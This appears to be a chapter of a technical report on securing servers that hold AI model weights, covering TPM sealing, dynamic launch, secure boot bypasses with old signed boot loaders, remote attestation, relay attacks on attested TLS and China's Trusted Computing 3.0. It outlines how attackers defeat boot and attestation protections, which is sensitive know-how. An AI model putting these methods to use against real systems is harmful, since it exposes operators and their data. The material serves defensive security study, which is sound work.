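A TPM can also *seal* a secret, encrypting it so that the TPM will release it only when chosen registers hold chosen values.

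Suppose a company stores a model's weights on a server's encrypted disk. During installation, it gives the TPM the disk key and a policy that lists the expected values of registers 4 and 9. The TPM returns the key in an encrypted package. At each start, a program in the initrd passes the package back to the TPM, which releases the key if the current register values match the policy. If someone has replaced the kernel, register 9 does not match and the weights stay encrypted.

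Sealing does not use the event log, so the TPM can only release the key or withhold it. This is why a TPM has many registers. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a few would be enough for attestation, since a verifier can find the details in the log. Separate registers let the owner choose which changes should block the key. For example, a policy can leave out register 5, which changes whenever someone alters the disk's partitions.

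A policy can also limit when the TPM releases a key. On a server that uses a unified kernel image, systemd extends register 11 with one phrase when the initrd starts and another when it finishes. If the policy requires the value the register holds between these two points, an intruder who breaks in later cannot get the key from the TPM. But by then the key and the decrypted weights are in the server's memory, where sealing does not protect them.

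### Dynamic launch

The record described so far begins at power-on, so anyone who relies on it has to approve all the firmware and boot programs that ran before the kernel. *Dynamic launch* starts a new record later, without restarting the machine. Smith and Philipson (2026), in *Secure Launch kernel documentation*, describe how Linux can do this with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology:

1. The boot loader places the kernel, the initrd and a signed module from Intel in memory.
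2. A special processor instruction puts the CPU into a known state and starts Intel's module. It also unlocks registers 17 to 22, which are reserved for dynamic launch.
3. The module measures the kernel and passes control to a special entry point in it.
4. The kernel's first code measures the initrd, the command line and the other settings before using them.

To prevent ordinary software from imitating this sequence, the TPM accepts commands at five ranges of hardware addresses, called *localities*, and the highest is reserved for the code that begins a measurement. The hardware that controls the connection to the TPM enforces this restriction because the TPM cannot check what sent a command.

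The power-on record and the dynamic record share only the TPM, so a verifier can assess the kernel without a reference value for every earlier boot program. The verifier must still trust the processor and Intel's module.

Devices that write directly to memory pose another risk, since they could change the kernel after it has been measured. The hardware blocks such writes during the launch. Afterwards the kernel must rely on the IOMMU, a unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Smith and Philipson warn against running the IOMMU in "passthrough" mode, which would leave the kernel completely exposed to these writes. The risk is especially relevant to AI servers, which have many GPUs and network processors.

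Linux users could already use dynamic launch on Intel processors through a separate program called tboot. Building dynamic launch into the kernel has taken years. *Secure Launch support for Intel TXT* (Philipson, 2026), submitted in May 2026, is the sixteenth version of the patches. It supports only Intel, with AMD and Arm to follow.

### Gaps in the record

The whole measurement record depends on the first code that runs. Nothing measures that code unless a separate module does so before the CPU starts, as in Trusted Computing 3.0.

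Genuine firmware can also omit measurements. UEFI firmware should measure the tables that describe the machine to the operating system. These tables can also carry passwords and other credentials. The systemd developers found that many machines don't measure them, so systemd now measures the most important ones itself. The boot record also omits most programs that start after the initrd, unless the server uses a separate system for runtime measurement.

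### Flaws in approved code

Secure boot and measured boot both examine a program before it runs. If an attacker takes over a genuine program afterwards, its signature is still valid and its recorded hash is still correct.

Researchers from Anthropic and Google found a flaw in EDK II that shows how this can happen. TecnoAndroid's *Firmware UEFI, falla nascosta da 16 anni espone i server* traces it to the driver that lets a server boot from the network, a common way to install machines in data centres. A malformed network message can corrupt the driver's memory and make the firmware run the attacker's code. Secure boot cannot stop this because the driver is legitimate, and measured boot may not reveal it because the attack changes only memory.

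Sealed keys may be at risk too. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* cites HD Moore, head of research at the security firm Dragos, as saying that an attacker could take control while the start-up process still has access to the TPM, and so defeat disk encryption. If the registers still hold the expected values at that point, the TPM would release the keys.

The attacker needs some control of the local network and has to adapt the attack to each server model and firmware version. A firmware update fixes the flaw, but each manufacturer has to prepare its own. TechRadar reported that the discoverers had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027, but the firmware company AMI published a fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it before most servers had an update.

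### Old programs with valid signatures

After a boot loader is corrected, an attacker can still install the old version on a machine, and secure boot will accept it until the machine's forbidden list blocks it.

In July 2026, ESET described 11 old versions of shim that could defeat secure boot in this way on most UEFI machines, whatever operating system they ran. In principle, an attacker who can write to the boot partition could replace the current shim with an old one, which the firmware accepts because Microsoft signed it. The old shim then accepts an equally old boot loader, which has a flaw that lets it start unsigned code. The attack can work even if the machine has never used the software that the old shim came from.

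Shim versions 15.3 and later defend against old boot loaders by keeping a minimum version number for each component and rejecting anything older. But shim itself enforces this rule, so an attacker can avoid it by installing a shim older than 15.3.

Microsoft fixed the problem by adding the hashes of all 11 programs to the forbidden list in its update of 9 June 2026, almost four months after ESET reported it. The fix protects only machines that have installed the new list. The Microsoft certificate behind the old signatures expired on 27 June, but this didn't block the programs, because UEFI firmware ignores expiry dates when it checks signatures.

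More programs of this kind probably exist. There is no complete public record of the shim versions that Microsoft signed before 2017. Nine days after the June update, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) described a similar weakness in other signed programs. The forbidden list also has limited space, typically 32 kilobytes, and the response to a single flaw in 2020, BootHole, used about 10 kilobytes.

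Revoking a certificate takes much less space than listing every program signed with it, but it also blocks the safe programs. If an administrator revokes the certificate before installing a boot loader signed with its replacement, the machine will not start. Microsoft was therefore slow to revoke the certificate behind its older Windows boot loaders, and attackers took advantage of the delay.

Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) reported malware that runs before Windows and exploits a boot loader flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2022. After an earlier attack, NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) had warned that the fix did not revoke the old boot loaders. Microsoft later provided a way to revoke the certificate, but most administrators had to activate it by hand, according to UA.News' *BlackX bootkit bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows*. TecnoAndroid's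 *BlackX, il bootkit UEFI che aggira Secure Boot con Baton Drop* reports that the victims, diplomatic agencies in Central Asia, had all installed the latest Windows updates.

The same problem can affect cloud servers. After another signed program proved vulnerable in 2025, Vijay Sarvepalli of the CERT Coordination Center advised cloud providers to confirm that their machines, especially virtual machines, enforce the updated forbidden list.

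Measured boot can expose an old boot loader that secure boot accepts. The firmware records the loader's hash in register 4 before starting it, so a verifier that checks this register will detect the change, and a key sealed to the register will stay locked. A key sealed only to register 7 is less safe because that register records settings and certificates, and an old loader and a new one may share a certificate.

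### Expected values change with every update

Owners do not always seal keys to register 4, because legitimate updates change it too. Several registers have this problem:

| Register | What changes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | A firmware update |
| 1 | Replacing the CPU, memory or other basic hardware |
| 4 | A boot loader update |
| 7 | A change to the secure boot setting, the certificates or the forbidden list |
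| 9 | A new kernel or other file that GRUB reads |
| 11 | A new unified kernel image |

A security update can lock out a server's owner. The June 2026 update changed the forbidden list and therefore register 7, so a TPM would not release a key sealed to the register's old value. An administrator can avoid this by calculating the new value and resealing the key before the restart. Otherwise, the server needs a recovery key, which must be stored safely elsewhere. On a large fleet, this work gives administrators a reason to postpone updates or seal keys to fewer registers, both of which help attackers.

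A TPM policy can also name a public key instead of fixed register values. The TPM then accepts any values signed with the matching private key. Register 11 suits this method because the publisher of a unified kernel image can calculate the expected value before release. The publisher ships the signed value with the update, so the server can restart without anyone sealing the disk key again.

Whoever holds the signing key then decides which kernels can unlock the weights. Signatures on older values also remain valid after an update, so an attacker could boot an old, vulnerable kernel and still obtain the disk key unless the policy rejects old versions.

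## Remote attestation: proving to others what a machine is running

Measured boot leaves a record inside the server, and the server's owner can seal keys to that record. A company that rents the server has to assess the record remotely, often over a network that the server's operator controls. In *remote attestation*, the server sends a signed copy of its measurements to another party, which decides whether to rely on the server.

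### The roles

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and it defines the roles below. The examples assume that an AI company wants to run its model on a rented server.

| Role | What it does | Example |
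|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces *evidence*, usually signed measurements | The rented server |
| Relying party | Decides whether to trust the attester with something | The AI company's key server, which can unlock the weights |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A service that the AI company runs or hires |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip that signs the evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
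| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that approved code should produce | The publisher of the firmware or operating system |

One organization can fill several roles, and which roles it combines affects security. A customer who wants protection from a cloud operator gains little if that operator also runs the verifier, since a dishonest operator could approve anything.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because the server can reuse a result, but each reuse relies on an older result.

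Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several attesters, such as an AI server, a *composite device*. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it and passes it on. A report from the CPU's TPM does not cover the firmware in the GPUs, which sign separate reports.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the AI company runs its own verifier and will release the key to its weights only to a server with approved software. The exchange could go as follows:

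1. The verifier generates a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the server.
2. The server's TPM combines the nonce with a hash of the chosen registers and signs both with its attestation key. The server returns this signed report with the event log and the attestation key's certificate.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the nonce it sent.
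4. It follows the certificate chain to an authority it already accepts, and checks that nobody has revoked a certificate in the chain.
5. It replays the event log and compares the hashes with its reference values.
6. It signs a result with an expiry time. The key server checks this signature, applies the company's own rules and releases the key.

Leaving out any of these checks gives an attacker a way in:

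| Missing check | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Save a report from before a break-in and send it again afterwards |
| Signature on the report | Change the hashes on their way to the verifier |
| Certificate chain | Sign a false report with a key made in ordinary software |
| Revocation | Keep using a key stolen from a genuine chip after the manufacturer has withdrawn it |
| Reference values | Run malicious software and report it accurately |
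| Signature on the result | Turn a rejection into an approval |

The verifier must also check the version of the firmware that produces the report. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack in which malicious start-up firmware could forge reports from AMD's confidential virtual machines without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A verifier that still accepts the vulnerable firmware cannot rely on a valid signature.

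Finally, the verifier has to protect its lists of accepted keys and hashes. An attacker who can add an entry to either can get a malicious server approved without forging anything.

### Freshness

The nonce shows that the TPM signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. It does not show when the machine took the measurements, which may have been much earlier. Let N be the time when the verifier sends the nonce, V the time when it judges the report, and d the delay between taking a measurement and signing it. Then:

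age of the signature ≤ V − N

age of the measurement ≤ (V − N) + d

If a server started 30 days ago and answers within two seconds, its signature is at most two seconds old, but its boot measurements are 30 days old. A verifier that wants to limit the age of the boot measurements has to trust the server to report d correctly.

Timestamps can replace nonces if the server has a trustworthy clock, but many trusted execution environments have access only to a clock outside their protection. Another method uses *epoch IDs*, values that a central service periodically sends to all participants. The server includes the latest one in its evidence, so the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each machine. But an attacker who delays these messages could make the verifier accept evidence from before a break-in as fresh.

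A server's state can change immediately after it signs a report, so no method removes the gap between signing and use. The relying party can only set a maximum age for reports and request a new one when the current one reaches it.

### Genuine chips and private identities

The certificate authority that certifies a TPM's attestation key sees the permanent endorsement key, but the services that later receive reports do not. A machine can have a different attestation key certified for each service. Two services that compare records then cannot match the machine by its keys, although the authority could.

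*Direct Anonymous Attestation* also hides the chip's identity from the authority. An issuer gives each genuine chip a credential, and the chip later proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The verifier learns only that the report came from one of a large group of chips.

The measurements themselves can still identify a machine if few others have the same combination of hardware and software. An attacker can also use them to choose which known flaws to try. Birkholz and colleagues therefore make the attester responsible for sending evidence only to verifiers it trusts, and the attester can request that the verifier attest first.

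A data-centre customer may want machines to be identifiable rather than anonymous. A manufacturer's certificate covers every genuine chip, including one in an attacker's own laboratory. The owner of the machines can limit which chips the verifier accepts by giving it a list of those machines' keys, or by acting as endorser and certifying only those machines.

A virtual machine's TPM may be software that the cloud operator supplies. Muhammad Usama Sardar (2025), a researcher at TU Dresden, asked who holds the seed for the endorsement key of such a TPM in Microsoft Azure, and who signs that key. If the operator does both, customers can trust the attestation report only if they trust the operator.

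### The verifier's policy

A *policy* is the set of rules a verifier uses to accept or reject evidence. The simplest rule requires a hash to equal its reference value. Others set a minimum firmware version or accept any hash on a list, which is useful while a fleet is being updated.

Cocos AI, a platform that lets several parties run AI computations on confidential data, keeps its attestation policy in a file on the customer's side. According to Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, the file contains the expected TPM register values, the hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, the minimum firmware versions, the chip's identity and the settings for checking revoked certificates. Each customer can decide what to accept without relying on a central verifier, but has to keep the file correct.

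Customers also need a reason to believe that a reference value belongs to acceptable code. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, uses a *transparency log*, a public record of software releases. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in the log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple would therefore have to publish a malicious build before using it, which gives outsiders a chance to find it.

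### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows that a particular key signed particular measurements after the verifier sent its nonce. If the certificates are sound and nobody has stolen the key, the signature came from a genuine chip.

The approved version of the code may itself be flawed, so a correct attestation report does not show that the code is safe, although people often infer this. The report also does not show that the server is still in the state that was measured. Even a new report with a new nonce contains the old boot measurements, so it can look correct after an attacker has taken over a running program.

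The attestation report does not show where the server is either, because a chip produces the same measurements in a guarded data centre and in an attacker's workshop. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession makes several kinds of attack possible, so a customer may need separate proof of who holds the machine.

A customer who receives a valid report over an encrypted connection naturally assumes the server at the other end produced it. This remaining inference caused the most trouble in 2026.

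### Attested TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a series of messages between client and server called the *handshake*. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the client usually chooses a secret number x and sends gˣ, and the server chooses y and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot. The server also sends a certificate for its hostname and signs the messages exchanged so far, which shows the client that it is talking to the certificate's holder.

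*Attested TLS* adds evidence about the server's software. Intel's design, set out in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), puts the evidence in the server's certificate. Designers have since developed several versions, including the one that Cocos AI used until 2026. In that version, the client sent a 64-byte nonce, and the server created a new key pair inside a confidential virtual machine. The server then computed

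report data = SHA3-512(public key || nonce)

and asked the processor for a signed report containing this value. The client recomputed the hash from the public key in the certificate and its own nonce. If the two values matched, it accepted the connection.

#### Diversion to another server

An attestation report identifies the software but not the server's owner. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that attested TLS protocols did not verify the server's identity, because they replaced the usual hostname certificate with attestation evidence. An attacker on the network could divert a connection to any other server that ran the same software in a trusted execution environment. Usama and Peg (2026) note that the connection could end in a different data centre, because the measurements don't include the hostname.

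If the other server has not been compromised, its protections still apply to the customer's data. But an attacker who has broken into one such machine anywhere in the world could divert other customers' connections to it. The customers would see the expected software and have no sign that they had reached the wrong machine.

#### Relay through an attacker

In a *relay attack*, the attacker stands between the client and a genuine server and presents the server's evidence as its own. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of protocols. It started from a model in which diversion was already fixed, so any attack found would be a separate problem.

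They tested seven values that a server could put in its report to tie it to the connection, and none prevented a relay:

| Value in the report | Known use |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design |
| Separate attestation nonce | None listed |
| Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
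| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated design and a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

When the report contains only a nonce, the attack is simple. The client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine server and returns the server's valid report to the client. The client then sends its data to the attacker, encrypted with a key the attacker knows.

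A public key in the report makes this harder because the client expects a signature from the matching private key. But an attacker who has stolen that key can choose their own value of y, sign the handshake and read everything the client sends. The report is still genuine, and all of the client's checks succeed.

Sardar and colleagues define three levels of protection, depending on which secret the evidence is tied to. The first is gˣʸ, the second is the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the third is the key that encrypts its application data, such as prompts or model weights. The third key depends on all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. Evidence sent during the handshake is one of those messages, so it cannot contain a value derived from that key. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level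 at most, and they propose a change to the server's signed handshake message that would reach that level.

#### How serious the relay attack is

Sardar and colleagues' findings led to a public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. To exploit the vulnerability, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. The record includes two severity ratings, one of 7.5 out of 10 and one of medium.

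This condition limits the danger considerably, because an attacker who can read all of a confidential virtual machine's memory can take the customer's data directly and doesn't need a relay. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, likewise holds that designs with the server's key in the report fail only if a private key leaks, which under its assumptions takes a physical attack. The software company Anjuna, in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself remain sound.

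But a key can also leak without the rest of the memory. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, cite programming errors and poor random numbers as possible causes. A flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, for example, meant they could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. The paper does not show that this exposed an attested TLS product, but the flaw makes it unsafe to assume that only someone with access to the hardware can obtain a key. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the criticism and acknowledge that their protocol's security depended entirely on the key remaining secret.

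### The vendors' replies

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly accepted the findings in February 2026 and published a security advisory without a patch in March. It later redesigned the protocol. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, reports that the new design achieves the second level of protection and stops the relay attack.

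In August Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical. One concerned a flaw that let its software for AMD processors accept evidence with an empty or missing report data field. Without that value, the client cannot connect the report to its nonce or the server's key. The error was in the verification code, so a sound protocol design would not have prevented it.

Edgeless Systems acknowledged in July that Contrast was vulnerable to relay attacks. In August it disclosed a separate critical flaw in the policies that Contrast generated, which did not always detect when someone substituted a different software image.

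Privasys, another maker of confidential computing software, published several advisories in September. It then archived the affected designs in two of its libraries and switched to performing attestation after the handshake. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) listed a further critical error in how older versions of Privasys's virtual machine software checked where data came from.

Meta uses attestation in Private Processing, its system for handling WhatsApp messages with AI. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the security firm Trail of Bits had audited the system without finding the relay attack. That audit did not use formal methods, the kind of mathematical analysis that ProVerif performs. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues wrote that both Contrast and Private Processing remained vulnerable. Their timeline of vendors' responses contains no acknowledgement from Meta.

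The Register reported on the research, and SC Media summarized that report in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty", partly because customers still depend on other services for identities and keys. Sardar and colleagues cite this comment as support for their findings, but it is about a broader concern and does not confirm the relay attacks.

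### Work on a new standard

The IETF has formed a working group called Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) to work on attested TLS. SC Media reports that the group is making formal verification part of its standards work. In July 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, archived its vulnerable prototype, and the designers of the related IETF draft withdrew that draft.

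The group still has to choose when a server should send its evidence. Under one current proposal, the server sends a first report during the handshake and can send more later. Sardar and colleagues object that the first report is not tied to any secret that the client and server share, and that the later reports make the first one unnecessary.

They favour *post-handshake attestation*, in which the client and server finish the TLS handshake before exchanging evidence. The server can then tie its report to the completed connection and send new reports while the connection stays open. The client must wait for the first report before it sends anything confidential. Sardar co-authored the post-handshake proposal and so has a stake in the choice, but other IETF participants have reproduced the attacks.

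Existing services may not have to wait for the standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen et al., 2026) presents TLSLatch, a system that attests that the server's gʸ came from inside the protected virtual machine and blocks outgoing traffic until this check succeeds. A relay attacker who substitutes their own value would fail the check, even with the server's signing key. Operators can add TLSLatch without changing their applications or certificates.

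Tying a report to the connection does not show the customer who owns the server, so preventing diversion requires a separate defense. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to a particular organization, which helps only if that organization keeps attackers away from its hardware. An ordinary hostname certificate can also identify the owner, but the client must still check the evidence on each new connection. *The Evolution of Remote Attested TLS* explains that a domain can have several certificates, so one successful attestation does not cover later connections to the same name.

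## Trusted Computing 3.0: a separate protection system that starts before the processor

A verifier that rejects a server's attestation report can withhold keys and data, but the server keeps running. Trusted Computing 3.0, a Chinese design, adds a second, smaller computer to each server. This computer starts before the main processor, checks the software the processor is about to run, and can prevent the processor from starting.

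### Three generations, as the advocates count them

The name comes from the Chinese security researcher Shen Changxiang and his colleagues. In *The Strategy of TC 3.0* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), they divide trusted computing into three generations. The first used fault-finding and backup components to keep computers reliable. The second began with the TPM, which records a computer's software. In the third, which they call "active immunity", a protection system runs alongside the computer's ordinary work and controls it without human intervention.

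The generation numbers are the advocates' own, not versions of an international standard. They do not match TPM version numbers either, since the second generation starts with TPM 1.0 and would include TPM 2.0.

Shen and colleagues argue that the TPM could not actively defend a computer whose basic architecture took no account of security. A lecture on trusted computing at TU Dresden also describes the chip as passive. The code that takes the first measurement is a particular weakness, because an attacker may be able to alter it. An early Chinese patent, *Credible platform module and active measurement method thereof*, moves this code into the security module and calls the result the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM).

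The term "immunity" comes from a comparison with the human body, which distinguishes "self" from "non-self". In practice, the protection system has a list of approved programs and blocks everything else. This can stop malware that nobody has seen before, because it is not on the list. But an attacker can still exploit a flaw in an approved program, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2016) overstate the protection when they claim in *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* that systems can become immune to both known and unknown threats.

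### Two computers in one server

A server of this kind has a *computing component* and a *protection component*. The computing component is the ordinary server, with its processor, memory, operating system and applications. The protection component has its own processor, memory and software.

The Zhongguancun Trusted Computing Industry Alliance's *Technical Specification for TPCM Based on BMC* (2025), which took effect that July, gives the protection component access to everything in the computing component. The computing component can only send messages back over a secure channel.

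Three parts make up the core of the protection component, and a management centre supervises it from outside the server:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM) | Starts first, fetches the code to be checked, stores the policies and carries out the response |
| Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) | Computes hashes and signatures, encrypts data and protects keys |
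| Trusted Software Base (TSB) | Interprets the policies and judges programs while the server runs |
| Trusted management centre | Sets the policies and reference values for many servers and receives their reports |

The alliance counts the TPCM, TCM and TSB together as the root of trust. Owners therefore have to assume that far more code is correct than the few instructions that take the first measurement in an ordinary computer.

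The TCM uses Chinese national algorithms, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. SM2 is an elliptic-curve method, so it is not post-quantum. openEuler's *Trusted Platform Control Module* abbreviates the TCM as "TPM" in one place, but the TCM and TPM follow different standards.

In the cloud design that Shen and colleagues propose, the management centre sends its policies to each physical server. The server adapts these policies to local conditions and gives each of its virtual machines a virtual root of trust.

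The TPCM can also sign reports for other machines. Xia (2021) used such reports in *Design and implementation of trusted network connection* to let two machines check each other before they connect. Trusted Computing 3.0 therefore keeps remote attestation and adds local control.

### The national standard

The national standard for the TPCM is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), which took effect on 1 May 2022. It is a recommended standard, but separate Chinese rules require trusted verification in some systems.

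The standard defines the TPCM as a combination of hardware, firmware and software that works in parallel with those of the computer. The module provides active measurement, active control, verification, encryption, signed reports and access to cryptographic functions. The standard also covers the module's own security, including user identification, access control, audit records, stored data and physical protection.

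The standard also defines a disabled state, in which the module accepts only queries and the command that enables it again. Anyone who can put the module into this state can switch off its protection, so restricting who can disable it matters as much as the checks it performs.

### A start-up under the TPCM's control

The alliance quotes the national standard's central rule: the TPCM should be the first component in the machine to run code. Chinese documents usually call the processor's start-up firmware the BIOS, an older name for it. A start-up proceeds as follows:

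1. The TPCM and TCM receive power while the main processor is still off, and the TPCM tests itself.
2. The TPCM reads the BIOS from its flash chip, and the TCM hashes it.
3. The TPCM compares the hash with the reference value in its policy.
4. If the two match, the TPCM lets the processor start. If they differ, it carries out the response in the policy, such as keeping the processor off.
5. The BIOS and each later program help the TPCM check the next program before it runs.

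*CN 121997327 A*, a Chinese patent application, shows how wiring can enforce this order when a machine first powers on. The flash chip initially connects to the TPCM, and the processor has no power. Once the firmware passes the check, the TPCM turns on the processor's power supply and switches the flash chip over to the processor. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design in which the TPCM also controls how the computer sets up its devices.

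CHIPS Alliance's warning about external security controllers also applies to the TPCM. Someone with physical access could supply genuine firmware to the TPCM for checking and different firmware to the processor.

#### Where the later measurements come from

After the BIOS, the TPCM gets help from small programs called *agents* on the main server. The alliance's specification divides the work like this:

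| Software to check | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|
| BIOS | The TPCM, before the main processor starts |
| Shim, or GRUB on a server without shim | An agent in the BIOS |
| GRUB | Shim |
| Kernel | GRUB |
| Applications | An agent in the operating system |

If an intruder replaces GRUB, shim hashes the altered file, sends the hash to the TPCM and requests the result. In the alliance's example interface, the result is 0 for success or 1 for failure, so shim receives a 1 and should not start GRUB.

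As in measured boot, an attacker who takes over shim while it is running could send the genuine GRUB's hash instead.

The example messages use IPMI, a long-established protocol for managing servers. They contain the program's type, hash and version, but no signature or nonce, so the channel has to protect against forged or repeated messages.

The example interface also has a code for the initrd, so the TPCM could close the gap that unsigned initrds leave in secure boot. But the management centre would have to either keep a separate reference value for each machine's initrd or give all the machines the same file.

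### Huawei's Kunpeng servers

Huawei puts the TPCM in the baseboard management controller (BMC) of its Kunpeng servers. The BMC is the first part of a server to receive power, and it already controls the main processor's power supply. Huawei's *Trusted Computing 3.0* describes a design in which the BMC contains the code for the first measurement and a dedicated TCM chip does the cryptography.

But a BMC also runs a web interface, remote-control tools and other complex software, any of which may have flaws. Huawei therefore gives the TPCM its own core in the BMC chip, separate from the *service core* that runs the management software. According to Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture*, this trusted core gets power before the service core and the main processor. The alliance's specification requires a separate core. It also requires the protection component to check the BMC's boot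 program and operating system first, then the TSB, and then the BIOS.

#### The gap before the processor starts

Huawei says its design closes a gap of hundreds of milliseconds between when the BMC starts and when the main processor gets power. During this gap, malicious software in the BMC could alter the BIOS before anything had measured either one.

Huawei's servers already had some protection against this. A Huawei security document (2022) explains that the BMC starts from read-only code, which checks the signature on the first firmware package. Each package then checks the next. Huawei's *Trusted Boot* explains that the main processor also has a root of trust, which checks the BIOS signature even when the server uses an ordinary TPM.

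The TPCM therefore adds a check to a start-up process that already blocks unsigned firmware. This check uses a list of approved values, so it can reject an old BIOS whose signature is still valid. The TPCM is also independent of the main processor, though not of the manufacturer, because Huawei designs both chips.

#### What the controller can do to a running server

Once the server is running, an agent in the operating system collects information about programs and sends it to the BMC. If a program breaks the policy or is missing from the approved list, the TPCM has four possible responses:

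- stop the process
- disable a processor core
- block a kernel module from loading
- reboot the server.

Some of these responses depend on the host more than others. In the alliance's specification, the TSB intercepts programs through agents in the operating system. An intruder who has taken over the kernel may interfere with those agents to prevent the TPCM from stopping a process. A reboot is harder to prevent because the BMC controls the power.

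A reboot is also much more disruptive. If the server is one of hundreds training a model together, restarting it can interrupt work on all of them. A false alarm could therefore be expensive, which gives operators a reason to choose milder responses that an intruder can defeat more easily.

#### Cost and coverage

Huawei argues that its design is cheap because every server needs a BMC anyway. The TPCM does not take up an expansion slot, and server makers do not have to change the board. This argument leaves out the cost of the separate TCM chip and of the software that customers need to run the system. On openEuler, outside suppliers provide both the management centre and the agent that runs after start-up. openEuler lists only one supported combination, the TaiShan 200 server (model 2280) with a particular BMC card.

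Huawei also says the design does not use the main server's computing resources. But checks on a running system can still add overhead. Xian Thermal Power Res Inst's *Dynamic measurement method and system for TPCM double system of memory zero-copy* (2026), a patent application, reports that existing TPCM systems have high overhead because they copy memory to measure it.

For AI servers, which components are measured may matter more than cost. Huawei says its measurements cover the BMC, BIOS, processor, operating system and virtual machines, but it does not list GPUs or other AI accelerators, which run their own firmware.

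### Cards, processors and drives

Manufacturers have put the TPCM in several other places. openEuler lists plug-in cards, separate chips and *IP cores*, which are ready-made circuit designs that a company can build into a larger chip.

A card or separate chip gives the protection system its own hardware but requires changes to the computer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *TeTPCM* that this has greatly limited the use of trusted computing. They instead run the TPCM on a chip from the Chinese company Phytium, in a trusted execution environment (an isolated area of the main processor), so their design needs no additional hardware.

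An earlier project, described in *基于 TEE 的主动可信 TPM/TCM 设计与实现* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2020), also used an isolated area of an Arm processor. It gave the security module a separate processor core so that the module could run independently of the host and monitor it.

Another Chinese chipmaker, Hygon, builds the module into its processors. According to openEuler's *Support Trusted computing(TC) feature for hygon CPU*, the same chip contains a TPM, a TCM, a TPCM and Hygon's own module for measuring a running system. The published Linux drivers send both TPM and TCM commands to one security processor.

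Putting both systems in one chip removes the exposed wires between them but makes them less independent. A fault in the processor could affect both the main system and its protection. In the faulTPM attack, researchers took over this kind of built-in security processor in AMD chips.

The newest location for the TPCM is a storage drive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Research and implementation of key technologies of TPCM based on secure SSD*, use the security chip in a solid-state drive to check the motherboard, BIOS, attached devices and network address. They say this is cheaper and easier to install than a TPCM card. A related patent application, *CN 122020745 A*, combines a secure drive with a trusted execution environment so that a computer needs no separate TPCM or TCM chip.

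A drive normally has no control over the processor's power or firmware flash, so without extra wiring it could not stop an altered BIOS from running. It could still withhold the operating system from the computer, but this protection would be weaker than the national standard's central rule describes.

| Location | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | TPCM cards | Separate hardware | Takes up a slot and may require changes to the computer |
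| Separate chip | Huang and colleagues | Can control the processor's power | Needs a suitable board |
| BMC | Huawei Kunpeng | Starts first and controls power | Shares a chip with management software |
| Main processor | Hygon; Li and colleagues | No extra hardware | One fault can affect both systems |
| Solid-state drive | Liu and colleagues | Easy to install | Does not normally control the processor |

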